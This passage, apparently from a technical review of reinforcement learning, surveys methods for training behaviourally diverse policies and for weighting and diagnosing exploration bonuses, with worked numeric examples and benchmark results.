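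The objection also applies to automatic methods. AutoQD needs a scale for deciding which states are similar, and it favours the kinds of variation found among high-scoring policies. Fu and colleagues supply the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball, which leaves out much of what a camera would record. AURORA's designers chose the robot's measurements and a training loss that gives large movements more weight than small ones.

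One reply is that designers usually have a purpose, which can settle the choice of descriptor. Grillotti and Cully point out that researchers have used two descriptors for the same six-legged robot. Leg contact suits a robot that may break a leg and need another way to walk, while final position suits a robot that has to navigate. Each descriptor is reasonable for its purpose, though neither is the correct description of the robot's behaviour.

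If the purpose is unclear, the designer can use several measures. For robot data, *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) reports the average distance between rollouts and the variation in their end points, directions and path lengths. *VendiRL* (2025) lets the designer choose how to measure the similarity between two skills, then uses the Vendi score to turn these similarities into an effective number of skills. By changing the similarity measure, the designer can use the same training method to pursue different kinds of diversity.

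A designer can also judge a descriptor by how useful the resulting policies are. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the friction and the robot's mass in BipedalWalker and tested the best policy from each collection. Across all the changes, AutoQD's collection did best in both tests, ahead of AURORA's by about 9 per cent for friction. Grillotti and Cully describe earlier work by Bossens and colleagues that built this kind of test into the search, looking for the combination of existing descriptors that best helped a robot recover from damage. A person still has to decide which kinds of damage to test.

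## Training agents to solve one task in several ways

After a designer defines what makes two behaviours different, training must produce policies that differ in that way and can do the task. One approach rewards skills that a classifier can tell apart. Another trains a set of policies together, making them differ while keeping each one's return close to the best. Other approaches add policies one at a time or collect varied solutions in a large archive. These approaches differ most in how they treat a policy that is different but does not yet do the task well.

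### Rewarding skills that are easy to recognise

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which needs no task reward. A single network learns all the skills, with the skill's number z as an extra input. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a skill z at random, with equal odds for every skill.
2. Run that skill for a whole rollout.
3. Have a classifier q guess from each state which skill is running.
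4. Give the agent the bonus r_bonus = log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill.
5. Train the classifier on the visited states and the policy on the bonus.

With ten equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.1. If the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 0.1, which is no better than chance, the bonus is 0. The bonus rises to 1.61 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.29 at 0.99, and reaches its maximum of 2.30 at 1.

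An agent whose skills are already recognisable can therefore gain only another 0.01 per step by making them more different, and the formula does not measure how large a difference the classifier relies on. Ten skills that hold a robot arm still at angles one degree apart can earn nearly the full bonus if the sensors are precise enough. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states makes skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse, so they also reward each skill for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions make the arm wobble by several degrees, the classifier confuses neighbouring angles, and the skills have to move further apart to stay recognisable. This pressure weakens once the gaps between the angles are larger than the wobble.

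In simulation, DIAYN trained a robot called Half-Cheetah to run forwards and backwards at several speeds and to do flips. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many different curves, though never in a straight line. The researchers also took the skill that happened to score best on each robot's usual task and trained it further on that task. This was faster than training from scratch on all three robots tested, not counting the practice spent learning the skills.

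DIAYN did much less well in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025). It was tested in four MiniGrid environments, small grid worlds where the agent sees only nearby squares, either as object codes or as an image. Each method had five runs of 40 million frames. The DIAYN agent spent 25 million frames learning skills and the other 15 million learning the task, because adding the bonus directly to the task reward could have stopped it from learning the task. Its average return was lower than plain PPO's with both kinds of observation. With object codes, a visit-count bonus did best.

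Kayal and colleagues suspect that the combination of few skill labels and many states encourages static skills that differ just enough to be recognised. The bonus is also higher in states the classifier already recognises than in new ones, which can discourage exploration. Their maps of visited squares show agents staying in corners and other easily recognised places.

The coverage figures complicate this explanation. With object codes, the DIAYN agent visited the largest share of positions in three of the four environments, so its problem there was using that coverage to solve the task. It also trained with the task reward less than half as much as PPO did. The result gives a designer little reason to use DIAYN to find a rare reward. The authors limit their conclusion to their setting, though, and the result doesn't rule out DIAYN for other uses, such as building a set of skills to adapt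 later.

### Practising the skills that are becoming recognisable

DIAYN practises every skill equally often, including those the classifier already knows. An earlier method called VIC learned which skills to practise, but it soon practised only a handful. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, use learning progress for this choice instead. At each step, every skill g has an error:

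e_g = 1 − q(g|s) if g is the skill being run, and q(g|s) otherwise

Diversity Progress is the fall in this error, averaged over all skills:

progress = average over g of (older average error − recent average error)

The method credits each fall in the classifier's error to the skill that has just run, and picks skills with more progress more often. If the classifier starts by guessing among ten skills, its average error is 0.18. Once it assigns 99 per cent probability to the skill being run, the average error is 0.002, so the total progress is 0.178. Almost no progress is then left to make, so practice shifts to other skills.

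In three environments with 20 skills each, agents trained with the method kept practising a wide range of skills, unlike those trained with VIC. On Half-Cheetah, the method's skills were easier to tell apart after 100 rounds of training than DIAYN's, though DIAYN's eventually became distinguishable. The experiments are a small proof of concept, and the comparison of speed rests on plots of the skills' trajectories. The method can make skills recognisable sooner, but because it keeps DIAYN's bonus, it adds no reward for differing in ways that matter.

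### A weighted sum or a minimum return

When there is a task to do, a designer can use a weighted sum of return and diversity, as with any other bonus. A constraint instead sets a minimum return, say 90 per cent of the best, and compares diversity only among the policies that reach it. Suppose training could produce three policies:

| Policy | Return | Diversity | Sum at weight 0.5 | Sum at weight 1 | Return at least 9 |
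|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | No |
| C | 9 | 1 | 9.5 | 10 | Yes |

A weight of 0.5 selects A, which isn't different at all, and a weight of 1 selects B, which has lost most of its return. The selection switches from A to B at 0.75. No weight selects C, because A beats it at every weight below 1 and B beats it at every weight above 0.71. The 90 per cent rule rejects B at any weight, which leaves C as the most diverse policy.

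Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, saw a similar jump in practice. They trained ten policies to make a simulated walker stand. As they changed the weight, the policies switched abruptly from being diverse but standing poorly to standing well with little diversity. When they set a minimum return instead, diversity increased gradually as they lowered the minimum.

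They also tried SMERL, Kumar and colleagues' method, which adds a diversity bonus only when the return is near the best. It could work well, but it required tuning both the minimum return and the weight of the bonus. The weight that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity with other numbers of policies.

### Pushing near-optimal policies apart

DOMiNO, the method that Zahavy and colleagues propose, starts from a list of features φ(s, a), such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The average of these features over everything a policy does is called its successor features, ψ. (The name strictly belongs to a version that discounts later steps.) Each policy earns

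r_diversity = φ(s, a)·(ψ_own − ψ_nearest)

where ψ_nearest belongs to the policy whose successor features are closest to its own. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

In the maze, let the features be (1, 0) in the short corridor and (0, 1) in the long one. Ignoring the start square, a policy that always takes the short corridor has successor features (1, 0), and a second policy that spends 30 per cent of its steps in the long corridor has (0.7, 0.3). Subtracting the first from the second gives (−0.3, 0.3), so the second policy's bonus is −0.3 for each step in the short corridor and 0.3 for each step in the long one. As it spends more of its steps in the long corridor, the difference grows and so does the bonus. But if both policies had started with the same successor features, the bonus would have been zero everywhere, so the method relies on small chance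 differences to get started.

DOMiNO then mixes the two rewards separately for each policy:

r = w·r_task + (1 − w)·r_diversity

Training raises w while the policy's return is below the minimum and lowers it while the return is above. The objective is still a weighted sum at any moment, but the weight changes with the policy's return. If a policy drifts from C towards B, its return drops below 9, so w rises and the task reward has more influence, which moves the policy back towards C. One policy trains on the task reward alone, and its return is used as the estimate of the best return.

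When the minimum was 90 per cent, the ten walker policies' behaviours included standing on both legs, standing on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, standing with the legs spread, and stamping. A designer can also set a target distance ℓ₀ between policies by multiplying the diversity reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest policy. At the target distance, the diversity reward is zero, leaving only the task reward. Beyond it, the diversity reward is negative and pulls the policies back together.

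Successor features are averages, so they ignore order unless the designer includes a history-based feature in φ.

### What a minimum return requires

Setting a minimum return requires a good estimate of the best return. If the best possible return is 10 but training has only reached 8, a 90 per cent rule admits any policy above 7.2, which is 72 per cent of the true best. As the estimate improves, some policies that used to qualify no longer do. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, found this estimate key to stable training. If it moves too fast, it suppresses diversity, and if it moves too slowly, the policies learn the task inefficiently. They use the highest value any policy has reached so far in training. This value never falls, which keeps the target steady, but one lucky measurement could leave it permanently too high.

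The percentage also has to suit the task. A 90 per cent rule would exclude the maze's long corridor, which earns 81 per cent of the best return. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes, in describing DOMiNO, that a percentage works only when returns are positive. If the best return is −10, 90 per cent of it is −9, which even the best policy can't reach. A fixed margin below the best return avoids this problem.

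A more serious drawback is that a minimum return can reject a policy that would have led to a better one. Suppose B returns only 4 because it has learned half of a detour around an obstacle, but would return 20 with more practice. While the best known return is 10, the rule keeps pushing B back towards policies like A, which run straight into the obstacle.

Requiring near-optimal returns isn't the only cause of missed solutions. Braun and colleagues found that DOMiNO explored too little in a maze and in robot manipulation tasks, where the robot may have to touch an object in a new way before anything changes. In their alternative, an evolutionary search first looks for varied, high-return movements, described as smooth curves. A set of policies then learns from these movements while continuing to practise. On four tasks, with five runs each, the method found more varied solutions than those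 it was compared with, without losing task performance. Its search stage also requires near-optimal returns, so its advantage comes from how it searches. Changing a whole movement at once can produce a different route, which changing single actions rarely does.

### Adding one policy at a time

A simpler procedure trains policies one after another. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, call theirs Diverse Successive Policies:

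1. Train one policy on the task reward and record its return.
2. Use the successor features of all policies found so far to compute a diversity reward.
3. Train a new policy to maximise that reward while keeping its return above, say, 90 per cent of the first policy's.
4. Add the new policy to the set and go back to step 2.

Training policies one at a time keeps the diversity reward fixed while each new policy trains, because the earlier policies don't change. It also lets a designer stop when a new policy adds too little. In DOMiNO, by contrast, each policy's reward shifts whenever neighbouring policies change. Braun and colleagues dealt with those shifts by updating their policies several times per step of experience.

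When policies are trained one at a time, earlier ones can't adjust to make room for later ones. Suppose behaviours lie on a line from 0 to 10 and each new policy goes as far as it can from the existing ones. If the first policy is at 0, the next two go to 10 and 5, and the fourth goes to 2.5 or 7.5, so the smallest gap is 2.5. Four policies trained together could settle at 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10, with gaps of about 3.3. Training policies one at a time also requires a separate run for each.

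The 2021 paper also analyses DIAYN's objective. With the other skills held fixed, the recognisability part of the objective is a convex function of how often the skill visits each state, so maximising it can leave training at a local peak that depends on where training starts. In small grid worlds, the best solution under DIAYN's full objective divides the states evenly between the skills, but training is not guaranteed to find it. According to the paper, local peaks may be nearly as good in practice.

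### Archives that keep weak but different policies

Archive methods would keep B. Novelty search, the oldest of them, scores a policy by how far its behaviour descriptor b is from the k nearest ones in an archive:

novelty = average of ‖b − b_j‖ over the k nearest archived policies j

Suppose the descriptor is the agent's final position, the archive contains 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k is 2. A policy that ends at 12 scores 6, while one that ends at 1.5 scores 0.5. The score doesn't include the return, but *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues, 2022) describes some versions that add it in a weighted sum.

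MAP-Elites, the best-known archive method, lets policies compete on return only with others that behave similarly. It divides the possible descriptors into cells and repeats a loop that *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) sums up concisely:

1. Produce a new policy, usually by making random changes to archived ones.
2. Run it, and record its return and its descriptor.
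3. Put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower return.

B is kept as long as it is the best policy in its own cell, even if A earns more than twice the return in another cell. Later changes to B may then complete the detour. Quality-diversity algorithms search for solutions that are both varied and good. AutoQD, which produces its descriptors automatically, is one of them.

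*Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients* (Lim, Flageat and Cully, 2022) compares such methods on tasks where following the reward leads into a trap. In *PointMaze* and *AntMaze*, the reward depends on the distance to the goal, and walls block the direct path. In *AntTrap*, a four-legged robot is rewarded for running fast and has to get past an obstacle. Every method that used a descriptor used the agent's final position. The table gives the median, over 15 runs, of the highest return in each method's final set of policies.

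| Method | *PointMaze* | *AntTrap* | *AntMaze* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (a standard method that also rewards random actions) | −126.2 | 204.7 | 1.06 |
| DIAYN | −68.0 | −6.2 | 0.20 |
| SMERL | −38.3 | 171.8 | 1.06 |
| MAP-Elites | −25.4 | 218.8 | 1.29 |
| MAP-Elites with gradient updates | −24.1 | 274.5 | 1.48 |
| GDA-QD (gradients and a learned simulator) | −24.2 | 342.2 | 1.87 |

SMERL reached the goal only in *PointMaze*, the simplest task. This fits the argument about stepping stones, because SMERL rewards diversity only in policies whose return is close to the best known, and ordinary training got stuck at the trap in the other two tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since the archives also held far more policies than SMERL.

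On *AntTrap*, an evolutionary method filled 2.9 per cent of the cells when it optimised only return and 28.8 per cent when it optimised only novelty, but its best return fell from 201 to −13. On *AntMaze*, optimising only novelty led to both wider coverage (42.6 per cent against 10.9) and a higher best return (1.23 against 0.97). Novelty can therefore be the better guide when the reward is badly misleading, but it gives the agent no incentive to perform any task well.

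Random changes are an inefficient way to improve a large neural network. GDA-QD therefore tries most changes in a learned simulator first and improves a tenth of the candidates with ordinary reinforcement-learning updates. Lim and colleagues report that GDA-QD matched earlier archive methods using a fifth as much experience.

### A small population instead of an archive

Archives also need many more cells as the descriptor gets longer, and each cell may hold a whole neural network. Some versions fix the number of cells in advance, so each cell covers a wider range of behaviour.

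Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, do without cells. Their method, RePPO, trains a small population with PPO and starts from this objective:

S = Σ f_i − Σ √(f_i·f_j)·exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖²/ℓ²)

The first sum adds up the policies' returns f, which must be positive. The second runs over all pairs and subtracts a penalty for similar behaviour, with ℓ setting the distance over which the penalty fades. Two policies that each return 10 incur a penalty of 10 if their descriptors are identical, 3.7 if they are ℓ apart and 0.2 if they are 2ℓ apart. A weak policy causes only a small penalty, so the penalty does little to make its behaviour differ from the others' until its return improves.

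Taken literally, the objective can reward failure. If one policy returns 9 and another with the same descriptor returns 1, the total is 9 + 1 − √9 = 7. If the weaker policy's return fell to zero, the total would rise to 9. Hedayatian and colleagues found that training on signals that reward a policy for doing worse was extremely unstable and led to degenerate behaviour that policies couldn't easily recover from. RePPO therefore always gives the task reward a weight of 1 and limits the total strength with which policies are pushed apart. This is again a weighted sum, but the push on each policy depends on how crowded its neighbourhood is.

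RePPO's policies scored about as well as ordinary PPO's in Atari games played from images, and were much more diverse. The networks used for these games are too large for most archive methods. On standard robot tasks, RePPO's balance of return and diversity was competitive with that of archive methods. Like DOMiNO, RePPO misses differences in the order of behaviour unless its step-by-step signals record them.

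### Useful behaviours that curious agents lose

An agent may also discover several behaviours without any diversity bonus and then forget them. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated humanoid and robot arm with two cubes, using only a bonus for prediction error. As the agent's model learned to predict one behaviour, the bonus for it shrank, and the policy switched to another.

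In one example, the arm first pushed the cubes around and up the sloping walls of its bin. After about 25,000 rollouts it could pick up a cube reliably. It carried cubes out of the workspace from about 40,000 rollouts, balanced them on edges and corners at around 70,000, and began to move both cubes at once after 80,000. The humanoid learned to balance on one foot, sit down and catch itself when falling backwards. Each new behaviour overwrote the previous one in the same network.

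The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 100 rollouts. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube, and it could use five randomly chosen copies as ready-made skills. Copies from between 10,000 and 30,000 rollouts sped up learning considerably, which makes sense because sustained lifting appeared between about 20,000 and 35,000 rollouts. With these copies, the new policy learned about as fast as one trained with extra hand-designed rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

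This was one task in simulation, with five runs per condition, and the agent received the cubes' positions instead of images. Saving copies is still easy to add to any run with an exploration bonus, but choosing among them is harder. A run of 100,000 rollouts produces 1,000 copies, and Groth and colleagues leave open how to tell which are worth keeping. A designer could use a behaviour descriptor to sort the copies into cells and keep the best in each.

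Using a population is another way to benefit from a changing bonus. Le Tolguenec and colleagues rewarded an evolving population for prediction error. This method found more policies that reached a reward than MAP-Elites did, and it did not require them to define a descriptor. Many slightly different policies visit a new area before the model learns to predict it, so the population explores the area more thoroughly than a single agent would.

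### Whether varied solutions help when conditions change

Zahavy and colleagues tested DOMiNO's ten policies by altering the simulated walker's body and surroundings or by repeatedly disabling two of its joints. They ran each policy ten times in the changed environment, picked the best one and measured it over 40 more rollouts. With small changes, the chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task. With large changes, it scored 1.5 to 2 times as much. The selection took 100 trial rollouts, which are easy to run in a simulator but not on a damaged robot.

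Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, ran the test on a real four-legged robot. Their method, URSA, trains one network to perform many skills, using a descriptor it learns from the robot's posture and joint angles. URSA trained on this robot for five hours. After the robot was damaged, a search program used the results of a few trials to decide which skill to try next. In one run with a damaged leg, the robot recovered within eight trials.

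URSA beat the other methods in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five real ones. These results are encouraging but not decisive, especially as the real tests had only two runs each. On the undamaged real robot, URSA also earned more reward than a single-skill learner, so learning varied gaits may have helped it find a good one.

More diversity wasn't always better. When whole legs failed in simulation, a method similar to DOMiNO, with only eight near-optimal skills, adapted better than URSA. Grillotti and colleagues attribute this to the near-optimality constraint. They also note that URSA's skills share one network, so several may depend on the same leg and fail together. A robot with many skills can therefore have fewer real alternatives than the number of skills suggests.

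Omissions from the descriptor also matter. URSA's developers expect that leaving the rear-leg joints out of its inputs would produce less varied rear-leg movement and worse recovery when a rear leg breaks. A designer who knows which parts are likely to fail should include them in the descriptor.

A robot with a good set of gaits must still find the right one, and most tests make this easier by returning it to a standard position before each trial. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) omits the reset, so each trial starts wherever the last one left the robot. Before any damage, the method runs each candidate gait repeatedly to learn how its performance changes after a short trial, since a gait that does well at first may not continue to. Using these records improved the final choice of gait in all three classes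 of damage tested. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to planning, with an archive of templates that an agent can switch between when its current plan runs into problems.

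## Weighting the bonus and diagnosing its failures

Even a small bonus can outweigh the task reward, because the agent may collect the bonus at every step but the task reward only once. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent gets a bonus of 0.01 for each step it spends watching a television. The exit is 100 steps away and gives a reward of 1. Walking there is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, while watching forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.0.

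In general, staying is worth more when

b/(1 − γ) > γᵈ·R

where b is the bonus per step after multiplying by β, R is the task reward and d is the distance to it. Moving the exit closer doesn't solve the problem, because the right-hand side never exceeds R. With a bonus above 0.01 per step, the agent does better to stay even when it is standing next to the exit. A more patient agent has a bigger problem. At γ = 0.999 the distant exit is worth 0.90, but the television is worth 10.

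### Finding the right scale

The best weight for one bonus is a poor guide to the best weight for another. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tuned four bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, all with the Rainbow learning algorithm. The best weight, β, was 0.00005 for RND and 0.005 for ICM. For the two pseudo-count bonuses it was 0.0005 and 0.1, although both use the formula 1/√n and differ mainly in the model that estimates the counts.

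Dividing the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation removes its arbitrary scale, so doubling every bonus does not require a new β. But it can also cancel a decline that the designer intended. If typical bonuses shrink from 1 to 0.001 as the agent explores, dividing by their current spread brings them back to about 1. A designer can avoid this by fixing the scale after an initial period, and should log both the raw and normalised bonuses either way.

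Normalising the bonus doesn't determine how much it should count against the task reward, so the designer still has to try several weights. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) reports better average results on three hard exploration games with a maximum weight of 0.3 than with 0.2 or 0.5. The choice made little difference on five games with frequent rewards, so tuning only on easy tasks can miss a badly chosen weight.

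### Letting the bonus decay

Lowering the bonus weight to zero during training lets the agent explore early and then train on the task reward alone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge* with PIES, which steadily lowered the weight of an RND bonus to zero by halfway through training. The average score over 20 runs rose quickly at first, then dropped as the weight approached zero and never recovered, so the agent evidently still needed the bonus.

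The good start probably had a simpler cause, which is that the initial weight of 1 was too high. That value came from the original RND experiments, which hadn't compared it with others, and halving it also sped up learning in a method without the decay.

With a fixed schedule for the bonus weight, the designer has to guess when the agent will find the reward. It is safer to tie the weight to the agent's success, as the *Minecraft* study did when it dropped mastered items from the bonus.

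### Separate estimates and separate policies

Many learning algorithms train a network to predict the return that will follow each action. If one network predicts the sum of both rewards, a large, steady bonus can drown out a rare task reward. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, use two networks instead:

Q = Q_task + β·Q_bonus

Each network learns from its own reward, and the agent chooses actions using the sum of the networks' outputs. The objective is unchanged, but each network can adapt to the size and noise of a single reward.

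They tested this in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with a coin in a random place. Touching the coin earns 1 and ends the rollout. The best policy for the task goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for a large novelty bonus avoids it and visits every other square. The policy meant for the task increasingly failed as the bonus grew when a single network was used, but was far less sensitive to the bonus's weight with two networks.

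That experiment already trained several policies together, an idea from *Never Give Up*. One network learns 32 policies, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3. The policies with positive weights keep exploring throughout training, so the designer doesn't have to switch the bonus off. Once training ends, the designer uses the policy with weight 0. The table gives average scores over three runs.

| Game | One policy | 32 policies |
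|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| *Private Eye* | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| *Venture* | 876 | 1,700 |
| *Pitfall!* | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| *Breakout* | 864 | 533 |
| *Beam Rider* | 114,600 | 68,700 |

The family of policies learned *Pong*, where the single policy had failed, but did much worse in *Breakout* and *Beam Rider*. Badia and colleagues suspect that what the shared network learns from the bonus interferes with the task policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most exploratory policy outscored the task policy, which had trouble learning the long sequences found through exploration.

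*Never Give Up* trains all 32 policies equally. Agent57 uses a simple algorithm to choose a policy for each rollout, favouring those with high recent task scores. Each policy has its own discount factor and bonus weight, so the algorithm adjusts both. In several games it chose exploratory policies at first and later moved to ones with high discount factors and little bonus, but in *Hero* it generally chose a high bonus throughout. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, though the last one, *Skiing*, took 78 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) builds on the same design to reduce the experience needed.

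A designer can go further and train the explorer and the task policy as separate networks, with the task policy learning from the explorer's stored rollouts. The bonus then can't distort the task policy's objective, whatever its weight, but the task policy has to learn from behaviour unlike its own. In *Never Give Up*, drawing half of each policy's training data from the other policies slightly lowered results on hard games. This suggests that the policies benefited from each other mainly through the shared network, a benefit that separate networks would lose.

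### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because its rewards cancel over a rollout. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends this to bonuses that depend on the agent's history. Its basic method, PBIM, adds the bonus as usual and subtracts it all on the last step. Because later rewards are discounted, the amount subtracted must grow with the delay. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.01 from the first step of a 1,000-step rollout requires subtracting 0.01/0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 229, on the last step.

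On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained with PBIM never scored. GRM, a more general version, can subtract each bonus again after a fixed delay. The best delay was a single step, which leaves the agent with little more than the change in the bonus from one step to the next. Even with that delay, GRM did significantly worse than plain RND.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* proposes a different correction, ADOPS, which estimates the task value of each action and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which actions look best. In one game, a variant that gradually introduces the correction outscored RND over 20 runs of each method (p = 0.038). This is promising but limited evidence that the method works in practice, and the optimality guarantee assumes accurate value estimates.

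Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat everything the agent has seen during training as part of its state. (BAMDP stands for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model of an agent that starts out uncertain about its environment.) The potential φ can then measure what the agent has learned as well as where it is:

r_bonus = γ·φ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

where h_t is the history up to step t. They prove two results. If the aim is to find the learning algorithm that earns the most on average over a known range of tasks, bonuses of this form never change which algorithm is best, and no other form guarantees this. For an ordinary agent learning one task, the potential must also have an upper limit and never fall. The best policy under the combined reward then eventually comes as close as one likes to the best policy for the task.

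The second result follows from the cancellation, which leaves the potential at the end of a rollout as the only part of the bonus that depends on the policy. If the potential keeps rising but has a ceiling, the amount it can still rise eventually becomes smaller than any chosen amount, and after that the bonus can't make a much worse policy look better.

Suppose the potential φ is the number of different squares visited since training began. In the maze with two corridors, φ stops rising at 24, and this constant matters if rollouts can end early. At γ = 0.95, every further step earns a bonus of 0.95·24 − 24 = −1.2. Walking the short corridor is then worth 0.63 − 9.63 = −9.0, so the agent does better by jumping into a pit at once, which is worth −1.2. Subtracting 24 from φ fixes this, because the potential is then 0 once the agent has visited every square, and the bonus stops.

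Lidayan and colleagues tested such a potential in MountainCar, where the car has to build up momentum by first climbing the slope opposite the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal ends the rollout. A bonus for distance from the valley floor got the car further up the slopes early on, but the trained agent avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential left the best policy unchanged but didn't help learning. When φ was a slightly smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far in training, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus. The results are averages over ten runs.

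They also suggest a version of curiosity that resists the noisy TV. Its potential is the best accuracy the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of transitions, so watching random pictures can't raise it indefinitely.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that the terms no longer cancel if the potential changes during training and the designer recalculates φ for only one end of a stored transition. Recalculating φ for both ends with the current potential avoids this error, although the reward still changes during training.

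### Failures that need no noise

A novelty bonus can fail even in a fully predictable environment. Suppose a building has two long corridors. The agent explores 60 squares of the left one and then, by chance, begins to prefer the right one. By the time it has explored the right corridor, the 60 squares it visited on the left yield almost no bonus, and the policy may have forgotten how to cross them. Reaching the unexplored squares beyond them is then a sparse-reward problem again. This failure is called detachment because the agent has lost contact with a promising frontier.

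The agent may also know the way to the frontier but fail to reach it, which is called derailment. If it takes a random action on 5 per cent of steps, and three of the four possible moves are fatal, it has a 3.75 per cent chance of dying on each step. Its chance of surviving 60 steps is 0.9625⁶⁰, or about 10 per cent. The random actions meant to help it explore beyond the frontier usually kill it before it gets there.

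Go-Explore, introduced by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues in 2019, addresses both problems by storing the places the agent has reached and how it reached them. It picks a stored place, returns there without exploring on the way, and explores from there. Returning is easiest in a simulator that can restore a saved state. A second stage trains a policy to repeat the best rollouts reliably. Taïga and colleagues cite a score of 400,000 for Go-Explore on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 14,000 for earlier methods that completed the first level. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Go-Explore used knowledge of the game to decide which places to store.

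Even without forgetting, an agent may pursue one area at the expense of others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD*, give a bonus for crossing from familiar states into new ones:

r_bonus = max[novelty(s′) − α·novelty(s), 0]

The agent receives the NovelD bonus only on its first visit to s′ in a rollout. RND measures novelty, and α = 0.5 worked best. Suppose the states on one path have novelties of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and those on another have 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. A plain novelty bonus totals 3.5 for the first path and 3.4 for the second, so it slightly favours the path through partly familiar states. With α = 1, NovelD gives the first path 0 and the second 1.9.

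The researchers then let agents choose among four corridors, with no task reward. The table shows average visits, in thousands, over four runs.

| Bonus | 40 squares | 10 squares | 30 squares | 10 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 66 | 8 | 23 | 13 |
| RND | 0.2 | 70 | 0.2 | 26 |
| NovelD, using RND | 27 | 23 | 31 | 26 |

RND barely explored the two longest corridors. NovelD split its visits evenly among the corridors, so each square in a short corridor still got more visits than each square in a long one.

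Within 120 million steps, NovelD solved every fixed MiniGrid task the researchers tried, while the other four methods failed completely on about half. In a seven-room environment, it explored every room within 5 million steps, while RND was still stuck in the fifth after nearly 10 million. But NovelD doesn't shorten the journey to the frontier or protect the agent from random actions on the way, so derailment can still happen.

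The MountainCar agent that avoided its goal is another example of a failure without noise. When reaching the goal ends the rollout, the agent can collect more bonus by postponing it. Badia and colleagues note that this conflict would disappear in the room with the coin if the rollout continued after the agent picked up the coin. The designer can sometimes change the task in this way, or can train a separate policy with no bonus.

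### Results across the Atari games

Taïga and colleagues asked whether the gains on *Montezuma's Revenge* carry over to other games. In work first presented in 2020, they trained Rainbow with RND, ICM and two pseudo-count bonuses on 60 Atari games. Their baseline was Rainbow with occasional random actions and no bonus.

On *Montezuma's Revenge* all four bonuses beat the baseline, but RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts, with both reaching about 5,000 points. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, and on *Gravitar* the baseline did clearly better. Across all 60 games, losses on some roughly offset gains on others. Tuning two of the bonuses on five different games instead of *Montezuma's Revenge* didn't change this. Training five times as long didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on *Montezuma's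 Revenge*. The agents stopped making progress, and their bonuses may have collapsed.

These bonuses may have added little to Rainbow because it already replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus that sends the agent back. Rainbow is a strong learner, so the study doesn't rule out that the bonuses help weaker ones.

*Never Give Up* includes a similar comparison with another strong learner, R2D2, and far more training. Adding RND raised the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* from 2,300 to 10,400, with smaller gains on *Venture* and *Gravitar*. It lowered the average on *Private Eye* from 32,500 to 19,500 and on *Solaris* from 6,000 to 4,300. These results support the finding that success on one game is a poor predictor of success on others, though each average comes from only three runs.

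R2D2 with the selection algorithm but no bonus beat the human benchmark on 54 of the 57 games, and its median score was higher than Agent57's. Agent57's exploration components mattered most on a few games where other agents failed. Designers should therefore try a strong learner without a bonus first, and test any bonus on several tasks, including some that don't need it.

### A diagnostic procedure

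A rising total reward can hide a failing agent, so the designer should log the two rewards separately. Useful plots include:

- task reward and success rate in test rollouts without random exploratory actions
- raw bonus and weighted bonus per step, broken down by place
- rollout length
- visits to each part of the environment, with the time of the last visit
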